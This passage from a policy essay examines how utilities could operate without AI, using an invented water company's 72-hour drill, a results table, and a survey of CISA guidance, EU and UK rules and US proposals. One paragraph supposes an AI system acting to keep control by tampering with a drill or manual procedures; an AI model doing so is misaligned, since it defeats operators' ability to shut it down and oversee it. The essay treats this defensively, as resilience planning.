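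Stockpiles give people time to find another way of providing a service, as coal did for the British government in 1984. A hospital can store medicines and a water company can fill tanks. Electricity is harder to store, so grids rely more on spare power stations and the fuel to run them. These reserves all tie up money, and AI that looks for savings will tend to recommend smaller stockpiles. A stockpile may also be useless if only the AI system's records show where it is.

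### A 72-hour drill without AI

A utility can find out how much it depends on AI by running without it for three days. Suppose a water company uses AI to schedule its pumps, set chemical doses and sort leak reports. Its tanks hold enough water for 24 hours of normal demand. The AI supplier promises to restore a failed system within 72 hours, so the company wants to know whether it can operate without the AI for that long.

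The company first tries the drill on a simulator and then in one district. Before the full drill, it lists every AI system it uses and everything that relies on them, and decides what will count as failure. It then disconnects the AI but keeps it on standby. An engineer can end the drill if the water might become unsafe, and ending it early counts as failure.

At first the pumps stay at their last settings and supply half of what customers use. After five hours the staff are running them by hand, and the pumps then supply a steady 70 per cent.

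| What the company measures | Result | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Service level: homes with safe water at normal pressure | 100% throughout | Less than 99% in any hour, or any unsafe water |
| Water left in the tanks | Enough for 1.4 hours | Less than 2 hours' worth, the reserve for fighting fires |
| Substitution time: from disconnection to steady manual pumping | 5 hours | More than 2 hours |
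| Operators needed per shift | 11, compared with 4 normally | More than 12, the most it can supply for three days |
| Hidden dependencies: things that stopped working and were not on the list | 3 | Any that staff cannot work around before it affects customers |

The company failed its own test, although no customer noticed anything. During the first five hours, the tanks supplied half of demand and lost 2.5 hours' worth of water. Over the other 67 hours, they supplied 30 per cent and lost another 20.1 hours' worth. That left 1.4 hours' worth, which is less than the fire service needs. To keep the full reserve at the same pumping rate, the staff would have had to take over within two hours.

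The result also shows that increasing manual pumping capacity would help. If the staff could pump 75 per cent of demand by hand instead of 70, the tanks would end with nearly five hours' worth of water, even if the staff still needed five hours to take over. An eight-hour drill would have missed the problem, because the tanks would still have been more than four-fifths full when it ended.

The most useful finding from a drill is often a hidden dependency. In this drill, the company discovers that its telephone system sorts calls with the same AI model, its chemical supplier accepts orders only from the AI, and the old pump program checks its licence through the AI supplier's cloud. CISA recommends keeping a list of AI components and the other components that rely on them. A drill can show whether such a list is complete.

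Staff may still use AI on their own phones without the organisation knowing. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that even system administrators with high-level permissions were using AI informally, and one interviewee thought that people working from home or on site might be using it on personal devices. Disconnecting the company's official systems would not stop any of this use. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use said it had blocked such tools early.

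A drill at a single company makes a wide failure look easier to handle than it would be, because everyone else's AI still works. Ten companies could each pass by planning to hire the same 20 retired operators. Regulators could compare the companies' plans to find such overlaps, and then run a joint drill. The plans should also work without grid electricity, because an AI system that has lost its own power cannot help restart a power station.

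If the danger is an AI system that acts to keep control, the company has to prevent the system from interfering with the drill. It should store the old program and the manual instructions where the AI cannot alter them, and people should judge the results without the AI's analysis. Even then, a good result shows only that the staff can manage without the AI's help, not that they could manage while it was working against them.

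### Laws, guidance and proposals

Existing rules cover parts of this, but few require operators to show that they can manage without AI. CISA's guidance comes closest, recommending that AI systems in infrastructure be able to hand over to ordinary automation or manual operation, and that emergency plans explain how to bypass or replace the AI. But the guidance is voluntary, and it does not specify how many hours or days an operator should be able to run without AI.

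For AI safety components in infrastructure, the EU's binding AI Act requires human oversight, documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. Even then, the Act will mainly regulate the AI system, so a utility could use a fully compliant system while its staff had forgotten how to run the pumps.

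The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to make and test plans for leaving the suppliers of important computer services. European supervisors also oversee suppliers that they consider critical to the whole financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. In Britain, banks must set a limit on how long each important service can be disrupted and show that they can stay within it. Energy and water regulators could apply the same rule to the loss of AI.

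American policy still consists mostly of proposals. In a December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues base their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations on experience with earlier technologies. They argue that the money now going into AI could support the extra cost of resilience, whereas changing course later may be too expensive.

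Kolasky, one of its three authors, separately calls in *From Code to Concrete* for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems AI depends on, so that a failure in one part does not become a general outage. This would make losing AI less likely, but it would not by itself help a utility that had already lost it.

The proposal to make AI an official critical infrastructure sector has the same limitation. ARI (2026) concludes that AI qualifies under the US government's criteria, which include whether a disruption would do debilitating damage and whether existing rules manage the risks well enough. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools, with CISA as the lead agency. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026)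 points out that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

A later SC Media commentary, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, argued for the proposal, which the government had not yet adopted. The commentary also called for a joint commitment to plan for recovery as well as prevention. Planning for recovery is important because better protection for AI companies might encourage utilities to rely on them more and practise less.

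Republicans in the House of Representatives introduced four narrower bills in November 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one would help federal agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, restrict what each can reach and shut it off. Another would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, with no power to regulate. The first bill would give agencies the list of running systems they need for a shutdown, but it applies to federal civilian networks and not to privately owned power or water companies.

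Industry groups are asking for some of the missing measures. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) makes 18 recommendations and argues that keeping services running should become a central aim of American policy on AI security. techUK wants the British government to map where infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it. Both groups represent companies that could sell the resulting services, but such a map would be useful regardless of who supplied it.

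### The case against fallbacks

Fallbacks cost money every year and may never be needed. The invented water company would pay £820,000 a year for its extra operators and manual days. Suppose a three-day loss of AI would do £50 million of harm without them and £9 million with them. The fallback would prevent £41 million of harm, so it is worth its cost if the annual chance of such a loss is above 2 per cent. But if customers bear nine-tenths of the harm, the company gains from the fallback only if that chance is above 20 per cent. A company may therefore save money by refusing a fallback that would be worth its cost to society as a whole, which is a good argument for letting it recover the cost through water bills.

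Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can also be a competitive advantage. He counts a country's gains from AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and uses four scenarios to show how a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive. This answers the fear that cautious countries must fall behind, although scenarios can't show how large the advantage would be.

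Evidence from other disasters gives some support for spending on preparation. Mukunda's *Americans are better preppers than their government* cites official estimates that each dollar spent on flood protection prevents $3 to $4 of damage over 30 years. But engineers have long records of floods, and nobody has a comparable record of how often utilities lose their AI.

Drills can also kill people. In the hospital example from *Takeover Not Required*, AI saves an extra 100 patients a week, so switching it off for three days would cause about 43 deaths. No hospital should accept that for the sake of practice. Its doctors could instead record their own decisions before seeing the AI's, so that they practise their judgement while patients still benefit from the AI, and rehearse the rest on simulators. Switching the AI off completely makes more sense at a water company, where the tanks protect customers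 while the staff learn.

AI may also make infrastructure safer than any fallback could. It can detect failing equipment early, and MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that a manager at the US standards agency described using AI simulations to plan for an attack on the grid. At the same event, CISA's Rob Karas said that internet outages were only slightly more common during the week of the November ground stop than over the previous year. His figures give some reason to doubt the alarm that followed, though a count of outages is a poor guide to how many people each one affected.

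Karas also described asking AI to take apart a web application. The AI found a way to run its own commands on the computer, and three testers with 60 years of combined experience could not work out how. A utility that refused to use such a tool would leave weaknesses for attackers to find, but if it relied on the tool completely, it might have nobody who understood the repairs.

People are not always safer than AI in an emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that people under stress misjudge more and notice less. CISA advises operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they return to a system without AI. If minor errors trigger the switch, tired staff will keep taking over from a system that was doing better than they can, but if only severe failures do, staff will take over too late, for example when storage tanks are already half empty.
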